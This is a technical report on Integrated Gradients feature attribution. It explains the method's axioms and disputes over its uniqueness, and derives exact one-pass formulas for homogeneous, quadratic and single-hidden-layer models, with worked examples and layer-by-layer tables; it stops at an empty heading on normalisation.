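# Computing axiomatic attributions: exact formulas from a single pass and numerical path integrals

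## What path-based attributions compute and why they are expensive

An attribution splits one output of a machine-learning model among its input features. It assigns each feature a number for its contribution, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The features can be the pixels of an image, the words of a question or the fields of an insurance application. The output is usually a classifier's score for a single class.

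Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they require. For "what is the total number of points scored", the network predicted a numeric answer, and the attribution credited the words "total number". For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", it predicted a yes/no answer, and part of the credit went to "charles", a correlation nobody would include in a handwritten rule. In a chemistry model they also examined, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%. These percentages only make sense if the contributions add up to the score.

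Many methods produce such lists, and they disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. There are no known correct attributions to check the methods against, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural test input. They therefore wrote down properties that an attribution ought to have and looked for a method that has them, which led them to Integrated Gradients (IG).

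### The baseline, the path and the formula

Measuring a feature's contribution requires a case in which the feature is absent. The baseline is a reference input that represents this absence. For images it is often a black picture, and for text a string of all-zero embedding vectors (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). Sarpong and Commey also list the average of the data and a random training example. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that under a black baseline every black pixel receives an attribution of exactly zero, which is awkward when those pixels depict the subject of the picture, such as a blackbird.

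Write $F$ for the model with one output picked out, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input with its $n$ features, and $x'$ for the baseline. As a number $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ travels in a straight line from baseline to input. For a photograph and a black baseline, this amounts to turning up the brightness. The IG attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

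IG multiplies the distance that feature $i$ moves (the factor in front) by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the slope at one point of the line, and the integral averages it over the line.

Any other curve from $x'$ to $x$ defines an attribution in the same way, and these methods are called path methods. The attributions depend on the curve. For example, *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) considers $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and curves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the curve, and the attribution of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature one half. A curve below the line gives $x_2$ more than $x_1$, although the two features play identical roles in the product.

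### What one gradient costs

A forward pass runs the model from input to output, layer by layer. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, reusing the intermediate values of the forward pass. It yields the slopes for all $n$ features at once, which together form the gradient. One forward and one backward pass make one gradient evaluation, the natural unit for measuring computation in the rest of this report.

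*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that estimating the gradient by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the model takes $n + 1$ forward passes for $n$ features and is inexact. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, that means 10,001 passes. The backward pass avoids this. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the whole gradient takes less than six times the computation needed to evaluate the function, and typically two to three times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. Neither multiple grows with the number of features. However, the backward pass needs more memory, because the intermediate values have to stay available until it has used them.

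### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

Input×Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the gradient at the input, so it needs only one gradient evaluation. For a linear model this is exact, because the slope is the same everywhere.

Sundararajan and colleagues show how a single gradient can give the wrong attribution, using the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and only one feature could have caused the change. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so Input×Gradient assigns that feature 0. The gradient at the baseline is 1, and multiplying it by the distance 2 gives 2, twice the actual change. No single gradient on this path gives the right answer, because each one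 leads to either 0 or 2. The average gradient does give the right answer. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1.

Classifiers saturate in much the same way once they are confident, and the features that made them confident then have small gradients.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned this failure, and some others, into axioms:

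- Sensitivity (a): if input and baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), also known as dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend has attribution zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function have the same attributions, whatever their internals.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
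- Linearity: the attributions of a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their attributions are equal.

Input×Gradient fails sensitivity (a), as the example shows. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score back through the layers, fail implementation invariance. They replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

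IG has all six properties. Completeness is the one that a user can check on a computer, and it follows from the chain rule in two lines:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

Networks with ReLUs have kinks, where they are not differentiable. The original paper assumed that completeness holds for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas show that this is not enough, and prove completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous (their steepness has a finite bound) and differentiable at almost every point *of the path*. Ordinary networks meet the first condition but can fail the second if the path runs along a kink. For example, the partial derivatives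 of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ exist nowhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined for that path.

### Where the formula comes from, and how unique it is

The same formula appears in economics, as a rule for splitting the cost of a joint project among several parties. Let $x_i$ be the amount that party $i$ demands and $F(x)$ the cost of meeting all demands. The Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974 scales all demands up together from zero and charges each party, for every unit it demands, its marginal cost averaged along that path. IG is this rule with the model in place of the cost function and the baseline in place of zero demand.

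Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed both the rule and an argument for its uniqueness. They used a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman to argue that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then argued that, among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry. Both steps turned out to have gaps.

Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that cost shares are never negative, but a model's output can fall as well as rise. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample using a path that doubles back. Attributions computed along this path satisfy all the listed axioms, but they can be negative for a feature of a function that only rises. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions whenever moving any feature from its baseline value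 towards its input value never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy all the axioms are then averages over paths that never double back. This set is still large and includes the Shapley value from game theory.

The argument that symmetry narrows path methods to the straight line fails for a simpler reason. Symmetry only constrains features whose values are equal to each other in both the baseline and the input. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in that case and curved otherwise, and it satisfies the axiom as worded. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a method used in practice, is also proven to preserve symmetry, and its path is not straight.

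*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the combinations of axioms that do single out IG. In the table, "smooth" means real-analytic, so the function equals its Taylor series around every point.

| Axioms | Singles IG out among | For which models |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | methods with one path that never doubles back | smooth models and ReLU networks |
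| Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | all baseline methods | smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity | all baseline methods | smooth models; ReLU networks if one adds non-decreasing positivity |
| Fixed split of monomials, continuity under Taylor approximation | all baseline methods | smooth models |

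Affine scale invariance means that converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change the attributions. Under proportionality, if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's share is proportional to its value. Under symmetric monotonicity, a feature whose slope is nowhere larger than another's cannot have a larger attribution per unit of change. With a zero baseline, IG splits a monomial's output among its features in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output and $x_2$ the rest, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

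How compelling this is depends on the axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors than for pixels. They also think it unlikely that there is a single best method. In its post *Interpretability*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research applies IG between the hidden layers of a network and proposes another axiom. If the coordinates are rotated so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should receive all the attribution. This is sensible for a layer with no preferred coordinates, but the proof sketch starts from the uncorrected form of Friedman's theorem, so it needs the same correction. One commenter on the post doubts that completeness is worth having in the first place.

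Computing IG does not require settling the dispute. IG has a definite value wherever the integral exists, so we can ask how close a given procedure comes to it.

### The price of the average

For most networks nobody has a formula for the integral. The standard remedy is to take the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points of the path and average:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{cost} = m \times \text{one gradient evaluation}.$$

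With $m = 1$ and a zero baseline, this is Input×Gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system they describe as highly nonlinear. They advise comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$ and raising $m$ if the difference, called the completeness gap, is too large. The gap helps detect numerical errors, but it can be small even when the errors are not, because errors in different features can cancel. On the earlier saturating function, an odd number $m$ of points gives $1 - 1/m$ instead of 1, so 21 points leave a gap of just under 5%.

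Computing a gradient takes as much compute as two to three forward passes, so attributing one output with 20 to 300 points along the path takes as much as 40 to 900 ordinary predictions. In translation, each output token needs its own attribution. "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren" has at least five tokens, so attributing all of them takes at least 500 backward passes with 100 points per token, or 5,000 with 1,000 points.

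Another commenter on the Apollo post asked whether it would be faster than IG to set a feature to its baseline value and rerun the model. It is faster for a single interaction between two features, because it takes one forward pass instead of $m$ gradient evaluations. For all pairs of features between two layers of width $d$, rerunning takes $d^2$ forward passes and IG takes about $d \times m$ forward and backward passes, so IG is faster once $d$ is much larger than $m$.

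The choice of method therefore depends first on whether one gradient evaluation can give the exact average. It can when the baseline is zero and the model is homogeneous, meaning that scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. Some other models have enough structure for a small, fixed number of gradient evaluations to give the exact average. Otherwise, one approximates the integral and decides how large a completeness gap to tolerate. If approximation takes too much compute, there are one-pass substitutes, which are fast because they do not compute the average.

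## When one gradient evaluation gives the exact attribution

In symbols, a function $F$ is homogeneous of degree $k$ if

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x) \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 0 .$$

A weighted sum of features has degree 1, since doubling every feature doubles the sum. The product $x_1 x_2$ has degree 2. ReLU has degree 1, because multiplying a number by a positive factor never changes its sign. If $k$ is positive and $F$ is defined at zero, then $F(0) = 0$, because $F(0) = \alpha^k F(0)$ for every $\alpha$.

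*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that for such a function and a zero baseline, IG equals Input×Gradient divided by $k$, so one gradient evaluation at the input replaces the integral.

### The derivation

Differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to $x_i$. On the left, the chain rule brings out a factor $\alpha$, so $\alpha\,\partial_i F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k\,\partial_i F(x)$, where $\partial_i F$ is short for $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives

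$$\partial_i F(\alpha x) = \alpha^{k-1}\,\partial_i F(x).$$

With a zero baseline, the points on the path are exactly the points $\alpha x$. The gradient at the input therefore determines the gradient everywhere on the path, and we can insert it into the definition of IG:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\,\partial_i F(x)\, d\alpha = x_i\,\partial_i F(x) \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \partial_i F(x).$$

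For $k = 1$, the gradient is the same at every point of the path, so its average equals its final value. For $k = 2$, the gradient grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its average is half its final value. The monomial $x_1^{100} x_2$ has degree 101, and $x_1\,\partial_1 F$ is 100 times the output. Dividing by 101 gives $x_1$ the 100/101 share of the output that IG assigns to it.

Hesse and colleagues state the result for $k \geq 1$, but the derivation only needs the integral of $\alpha^{k-1}$ to be finite, which it is for every $k > 0$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the gradient can grow without bound near the baseline, but their proof already covers this case because it integrates from a small positive $\beta$ to 1 and then lets $\beta$ go to 0. For example, $F(x) = \sqrt{x}$ has degree ½. At $x = 9$, the gradient is 1/6 and Input×Gradient is 1.5. Dividing by ½ gives 3, the change in the output.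 The formula fails at $k = 0$, the degree of functions like $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$, which is constant along every ray from zero and undefined at zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) had already proved the linear case in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their example model predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. With \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, Input×Gradient and IG both attribute \$105,000 to the first investment and \$10,000 to the second, even though an extra dollar would return \$10 in the second and only \$1.05 in the first. They also show that, on linear models, setting one feature to zero and measuring the change in output gives the same attributions.

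For homogeneous models in general, a feature's IG attribution need not equal the drop in output when that feature is set to zero. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), IG gives each feature one half, but setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

### What homogeneity rules out

The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, on which Input×Gradient fails, has a flat part because of its two constants. A function that is homogeneous of positive degree cannot level off like this between zero and the input. Its output along the path is $\alpha^k F(x)$, which keeps moving away from zero as $\alpha$ increases unless $F(x)$ is zero. By the same reasoning, a softmax probability is never homogeneous of positive degree, because it cannot exceed 1, so the formula has to be applied to the logit.

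Hesse and colleagues call networks of degree 1 X-DNNs, and they call Input×Gradient on such a network X-Gradient. Unlike Input×Gradient in general, X-Gradient has all the axiomatic properties of IG. They also propose an axiom that scaling both the input and the baseline by a positive factor should scale the attributions by that factor. Multiplying the pixel values of a photograph by 0.3 then multiplies every pixel's attribution by 0.3, so the relative importance of the pixels stays the same. This is natural for a network of degree 1, but at degree 2 the same change multiplies exact IG attributions by 0.09, so it is hard to see the axiom as a requirement for attributions in general.

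Feeding a function of degree $k$ into one of degree $\ell$ gives degree $k\ell$, so a stack of layers of degree 1 still has degree 1, however deep it is. *Euler's Theorem for Homogeneous Functions* (Border, 2000), a lecture note that Hesse and colleagues cite, lists the degree of the composition as $k + \ell$, which must be a slip. For a network with ten layers of degree 1, that formula would give degree 10, and dividing by 10 would make every attribution ten times too small.

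Kinks cause less trouble for homogeneous functions than for functions in general. Border proves, by comparing difference quotients, that a homogeneous function is differentiable at $\alpha x$ exactly when it is differentiable at $x$. Kinks therefore extend along whole rays from zero. If the gradient exists at the input, it exists along the whole path, except possibly at the baseline. Otherwise, the whole path lies on a kink.

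If the gradient does not exist at the input, the attributions can pass the completeness check and still be arbitrary. Clarke subgradients are limits of nearby gradients and weighted averages of those limits. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) proves that, for a locally Lipschitz function that is homogeneous of degree $k$, multiplying any Clarke subgradient by the input and summing gives $k F(x)$. A lemma in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2024) shows that multiplying the input by $\alpha > 0$ also scales the subgradients by $\alpha^{k-1}$. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1), the subgradients are all the pairs $(t, 1 - t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Each pair gives attributions that sum to the output of 1, and the function gives no basis for choosing one pair over another.

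### The converse

Hesse and colleagues prove that if a model is homogeneous, a fixed multiple of Input×Gradient equals IG at every input. Conversely, if this equality holds, the model must be homogeneous up to an additive constant.

Suppose there is a number $c$ such that $c\,x_i\,\partial_i F(x) = \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$ for every input and every feature, with a zero baseline. Sum over the features. By completeness, the IG attributions add up to $F(x) - F(0)$, so

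$$c \sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,\partial_i F(x) = F(x) - F(0).$$

Write $G(x) = F(x) - F(0)$. Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,\partial_i G(x) = \frac{1}{c}\, G(x).$$

This is Euler's equation. By Euler's theorem, a differentiable function satisfies it, with the factor $k$ on the right, exactly when the function is homogeneous of degree $k$. Differentiating the homogeneity condition $G(\alpha x) = \alpha^k G(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the equation.

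The converse needs the other direction. Fix an input $x$ and follow the function along its ray by defining $h(\alpha) = G(\alpha x)$. The chain rule, and then Euler's equation at the point $\alpha x$, give

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,\partial_i G(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^n (\alpha x_i)\,\partial_i G(\alpha x) = \frac{h(\alpha)}{c\,\alpha}.$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\Big(\alpha^{-1/c}\, h(\alpha)\Big) = \alpha^{-1/c}\Big(h'(\alpha) - \frac{h(\alpha)}{c\,\alpha}\Big) = 0.$$

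So $\alpha^{-1/c}\,h(\alpha)$ is constant, with value $h(1) = G(x)$. Hence $G(\alpha x) = \alpha^{1/c}\,G(x)$, so $F - F(0)$ is homogeneous of degree $1/c$. Unless $F$ is constant, $c$ must be positive, or $F$ would be discontinuous at the baseline. For ReLU networks the argument works on almost every ray, and the result extends to the remaining rays by continuity.

Three things follow for someone who wants to use the formula:

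- A constant added to the output does no harm. A bias in the final layer changes neither the gradient nor IG.
- For an ordinary ReLU network, the only multiple worth trying is $c = 1$. Its output along a ray is piecewise linear, and $\alpha^{1/c}$ is piecewise linear only if $c = 1$.
- The proof uses only the sum of the attributions. If Input×Gradient satisfies completeness at *every* input, then each individual attribution is exact as well. At a single input, errors can still cancel.

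### An example with two hidden units

A single bias is enough to make the formula fail. Consider

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

at the input $x = (2, 1)$, with a zero baseline. The points on the path are $(2\alpha, \alpha)$.

With $b = 0$, both ReLUs receive $3\alpha$ and are active along the whole path, so the gradient is constant at $(2, -1) + (1, 1) = (3, 0)$. Multiplying it by the input gives $(6, 0)$, which therefore equals the IG attribution. The output is 6.

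With $b = -1$, the first ReLU receives $3\alpha - 1$ and is off until $\alpha = 1/3$. On the first third of the path only the second ReLU is active, and the gradient is (1, 1). On the remaining two thirds it is (3, 0), as before. The average slopes are

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 3 = \tfrac73 \ \text{ for } x_1, \qquad \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 0 = \tfrac13 \ \text{ for } x_2 .$$

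Multiplying by the input (2, 1) gives IG = (14/3, 1/3), which sums to the output, 5. Input×Gradient uses only the gradient at the end of the path, so it still gives (6, 0).

| Bias | Output | Input×Gradient | Exact IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 6 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| $b = -1$ | 5 | (6, 0) | (14/3, 1/3) |

The completeness gap is 1, but the attribution of $x_1$ is off by 4/3. The gap is smaller because $x_2$ received 0 instead of 1/3, and this error partly cancels the error in $x_1$.

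The effect of the bias depends on the size of the input. At $(2t, t)$ with $t > 1/3$, Input×Gradient gives $(6t, 0)$ and IG gives $(6t - 4/3,\ 1/3)$. The errors stay the same as $t$ grows, but the attribution of $x_1$ increases, so at $t = 10$ Input×Gradient overstates it by only about 2%. At (0.2, 0.1), the first ReLU never switches on and both methods give (0.2, 0.1), so agreement at one input does not show that a network is homogeneous.

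The constant gradient on each stretch is typical of ReLU networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the gradient is constant within each piece if the path is cut wherever a ReLU switches. In this example, there are two pieces, each with its own gradient.

Biases matter a great deal in trained image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues compared Input×Gradient with a numerical approximation of IG on the ImageNet validation images. For each attribution, they divided the absolute difference between the two by the absolute value of IG, then averaged over all pixels and images.

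| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Hesse and colleagues trained the networks without biases separately. These networks are homogeneous of degree 1, so the exact difference is zero, and they attribute the remaining difference to the numerical approximation of IG.

The percentages for the ordinary networks give every pixel equal weight, however small its attribution. In the example with $b = -1$, the relative errors are 29% for $x_1$ and 100% for $x_2$, which average to 64%, although $x_2$ accounts for only a fifteenth of the output. The percentages show that Input×Gradient is no substitute for IG on these networks when the individual attributions matter, but they are weaker evidence of whether the two methods pick out the same important pixels.

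### Baselines other than zero

The same derivation works for a baseline $x'$ if the *change* in the output is homogeneous in the *change* of the input:

$$F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - F(x') = \alpha^k \big(F(x) - F(x')\big) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } \alpha > 0 .$$

To see this, define $G(u) = F(x' + u) - F(x')$ and apply the theorem to $G$ with a zero baseline. The result is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\,(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i F(x).$$

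A common way to get such a model is to subtract the average image from every input before it enters the network. If the network is homogeneous, the whole model is homogeneous about the average image, so one gradient gives the exact attribution for that baseline. "Zero" always refers to the numbers that enter the homogeneous part. In the digit-recognition networks of Ancona and colleagues, for example, the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, so the all-zero image is a uniform grey.

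A function that is homogeneous about one point need not be homogeneous about another. If we move the baseline to (0, 1) in the example with $b = 0$, only $x_1$ differs between baseline and input. The output rises from 1 to 6, so completeness requires an attribution of 5 for $x_1$, but multiplying the gradient at the input by the change of 2 in $x_1$ gives 6. Hesse and colleagues list the fixed zero baseline as a limitation of their method because it tends to give low attributions to features with values near zero.

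Quadratic functions are homogeneous about a point where their gradient vanishes. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) proves that if the baseline is the optimum of a quadratic function, the average gradient is a multiple of the ordinary gradient. The factor is one half, which matches the formula for degree 2.

### Quadratic functions: one gradient at the midpoint

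For a quadratic function, one gradient is enough with any baseline if we evaluate it at a point other than the input. The converse only rules out formulas that use a multiple of the gradient at the input.

Let $F(x) = x^\top A x + b^\top x + c$, with a matrix $A$, a vector $b$ and a number $c$. Its gradient is $(A + A^\top)x + b$, so each partial derivative changes at a constant rate along a straight line. The average of such a quantity is its value halfway, and therefore

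$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\;\partial_i F\!\left(\frac{x + x'}{2}\right).$$

For example, let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_1 x_2 - 4x_1$, with baseline (1, 0) and input (3, 2). The gradient is $(2x_1 + x_2 - 4,\; x_1)$, which equals (1, 2) at the midpoint (2, 1). Both features increase by 2, so the attributions are 2 and 4. They add up to 6, the change in the output from −3 to 3. The gradient at the input is (4, 3), which would give attributions of 8 and 6, more than twice the actual change in total. Rescaling both by the same factor would not correct them, because the first is larger than the second when it should be half as large.

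The formula covers any regression model with squared terms and products of pairs of features. Higher-degree polynomials generally need more than one gradient, but still a fixed number, as in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026).

### One hidden layer: the average slope of each unit

A network with one hidden layer also has an exact formula for any baseline, with biases and with any of the usual activation functions. Write it as

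$$F(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(z_j) + c, \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, $z_j$ is what unit $j$ receives, and $a_j$ is the weight of its output. Let $z'_j$ be what the unit receives at the baseline. As the input moves along the straight line, $z_j$ moves at a constant rate from $z'_j$ to its final value. The average slope of $\sigma$ over that interval is the total rise divided by the distance:

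$$\int_0^1 \sigma'\big(z'_j + \alpha(z_j - z'_j)\big)\, d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(z'_j)}{z_j - z'_j}.$$

The weights do not change along the path, so they can be taken out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_j a_j\, w_{ji}\; \frac{\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(z'_j)}{z_j - z'_j}.$$

For the example with $b = -1$, the first unit's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its average slope is 2/3. The second unit has an average slope of 1. The attribution of $x_1$ is $2 \cdot (2 \cdot \tfrac23 + 1) = 14/3$ and that of $x_2$ is $1 \cdot (-\tfrac23 + 1) = 1/3$. These are the same values as before, but this calculation doesn't require finding the point where the ReLU switches.

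If $z_j = z'_j$, the fraction becomes 0/0, and the ordinary slope $\sigma'(z_j)$ replaces it. In floating-point arithmetic, it makes sense to use the slope whenever the two values are nearly equal, because subtracting them loses most of the significant digits.

Logistic regression is the special case of a single unit, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, derived the formula for one unit with any differentiable activation. With $w_i$ for the weight of feature $i$, it reads

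$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\; \frac{(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i}{\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,w_j}.$$

Each feature's share of the change in the probability equals its share of the change in the logit. Features with zero weight get zero attribution, so a model with few nonzero weights has attributions with few nonzero entries. Chalasani and colleagues needed the formula for this link between weights and attributions because they were studying how a training method that shrinks weak weights affects explanations.

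Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, the bias is −2, and both features go from 0 to 1. The logit rises from −2 to 2 and the probability from 0.119 to 0.881. The exact attribution assigns three quarters of this 0.762 increase, or 0.571, to the first feature and 0.190 to the second. Input×Gradient gives 0.315 and 0.105, which together fall 45% short because the probability has begun to saturate. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, since a single unit's gradient is always proportional to its weights. For logistic regression with a zero baseline, rescaling Input×Gradient to satisfy completeness therefore gives the exact attribution. This generally fails with several hidden units, because each unit has its own ratio of average slope to final slope.

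The formula does not extend to a second hidden layer. The input to a second-layer unit depends on the first layer's activations, so it no longer changes at a constant rate along the path. The slope of the whole network is also a sum of products of slopes, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLift multiplies the average slopes, which makes it an approximation of IG in deeper networks. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) faces the same obstacle in a related problem, integrating a model's output along a line. Its closed-form integrals agree with numerical integration to within about $10^{-13}$ for a single stage of units, but it has to integrate numerically for stacked stages.

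### The cost in passes

| Model | Baseline | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous about $x'$, degree $k > 0$ | $x'$ only | 1, at the input | 1 |
| Quadratic | any | 1, at the midpoint | 1 |
| One hidden layer | any | 2, at the input and the baseline | 1, with average slopes |
| Logistic regression | any | 2, at the input and the baseline | 0 |

For comparison, Hesse and colleagues needed about 128 gradient evaluations before numerical IG settled on an ordinary AlexNet.

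The homogeneous case takes the least computation in practice, because its forward pass also produces the prediction being explained. The quadratic formula requires a forward pass at the midpoint, so computing the prediction takes another one. For a network with one hidden layer, the forward pass at the baseline only has to be done once if all inputs share that baseline.

The backward pass normally uses each activation function's slope at the current input, so using average slopes requires a small change to the software. Ancona and colleagues show how to make this change in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, by registering a custom gradient in a few lines of code. Logistic regression needs no backward pass, because its weights already give the direction of the gradient.

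## Checking or changing a network so that one pass is exact

One can check a network for homogeneity by doubling each layer's input and seeing whether its output doubles too. If this holds for every layer, the network is homogeneous of degree 1, and Input×Gradient equals IG with a zero baseline.

### The layers

| Operation | Degree | What happens when its input doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or convolutional layer without bias | 1 | Every weighted sum doubles |
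| ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU, absolute value | 1 | No number changes sign, so each one keeps its slope |
| Average pooling, bilinear upsampling | 1 | These are weighted sums as well |
| Max and min pooling | 1 | The same entry wins and is twice as large |
| Dropout at inference | 1 | It is switched off and passes its input on |
| Linear layer with bias, added position embedding | none | The added constant stays the same |
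| Sigmoid, tanh | none | The output levels off |
| GELU, SiLU | none | The slope depends on the size of the input |
| Clipping at a fixed value | none | The threshold does not move with the input |
| Softmax attention | none | The attention weights change |
| Layer, instance and RMS normalisation | 0 | The output stays the same |

Hesse and colleagues prove the result in the row on activation functions for any function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The kink has to be at zero because multiplying by a positive factor can move a number across any other threshold. Max pooling also qualifies because such scaling does not change which entry is largest. *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications* (2026) also lists the absolute value and dropout masks as operations of degree 1.

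GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU that are common in current networks. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so it gives 0.73 at 1 and 1.76 at 2, whereas a function homogeneous of degree 1 that gives 0.73 at 1 would give 1.46 at 2. Far from zero, both functions nearly equal ReLU, but the IG path starts at zero and passes through the region where they differ.

Softmax attention replaces each position's features with a weighted average over all positions. The weights are the softmax of scores, and each score is the product of a query and a key, both linear in the input. Doubling the input therefore quadruples the scores. If the scores go from 1 and 0 to 4 and 0, the weights change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.98 and 0.02, so the average is now almost entirely determined by the first position.

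### How degrees combine

Degrees multiply when one layer feeds into another and add when two quantities are multiplied. A sum has a degree only if all its terms have the same degree.

The rule for sums matters most in practice because of skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A skip connection around a branch $G$ of degree 1 keeps the degree at 1, since $\alpha x + G(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(x + G(x))$. Concatenating the two instead of adding them also keeps it at 1. But if the branch squares the output of a ReLU, it has degree 2, and the block becomes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 triples the output from 2 to 6, and no single degree fits all inputs. Input×Gradient at $x = 1$ is $1 + 2 = 3$. Dividing by degree 1 or 2 gives 3 or 1.5, but the output rises by 2 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

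Without the skip connection, one pass would give the exact attribution even with the squared ReLU. For example, three such layers with bias-free linear layers between them have degree 8, so dividing Input×Gradient by 8 gives the exact attribution. A gated layer that multiplies $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ by $Vx$ also has degree 2, so one pass is exact when the layer is in a plain stack but not when it is inside a skip connection.

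### Normalisation

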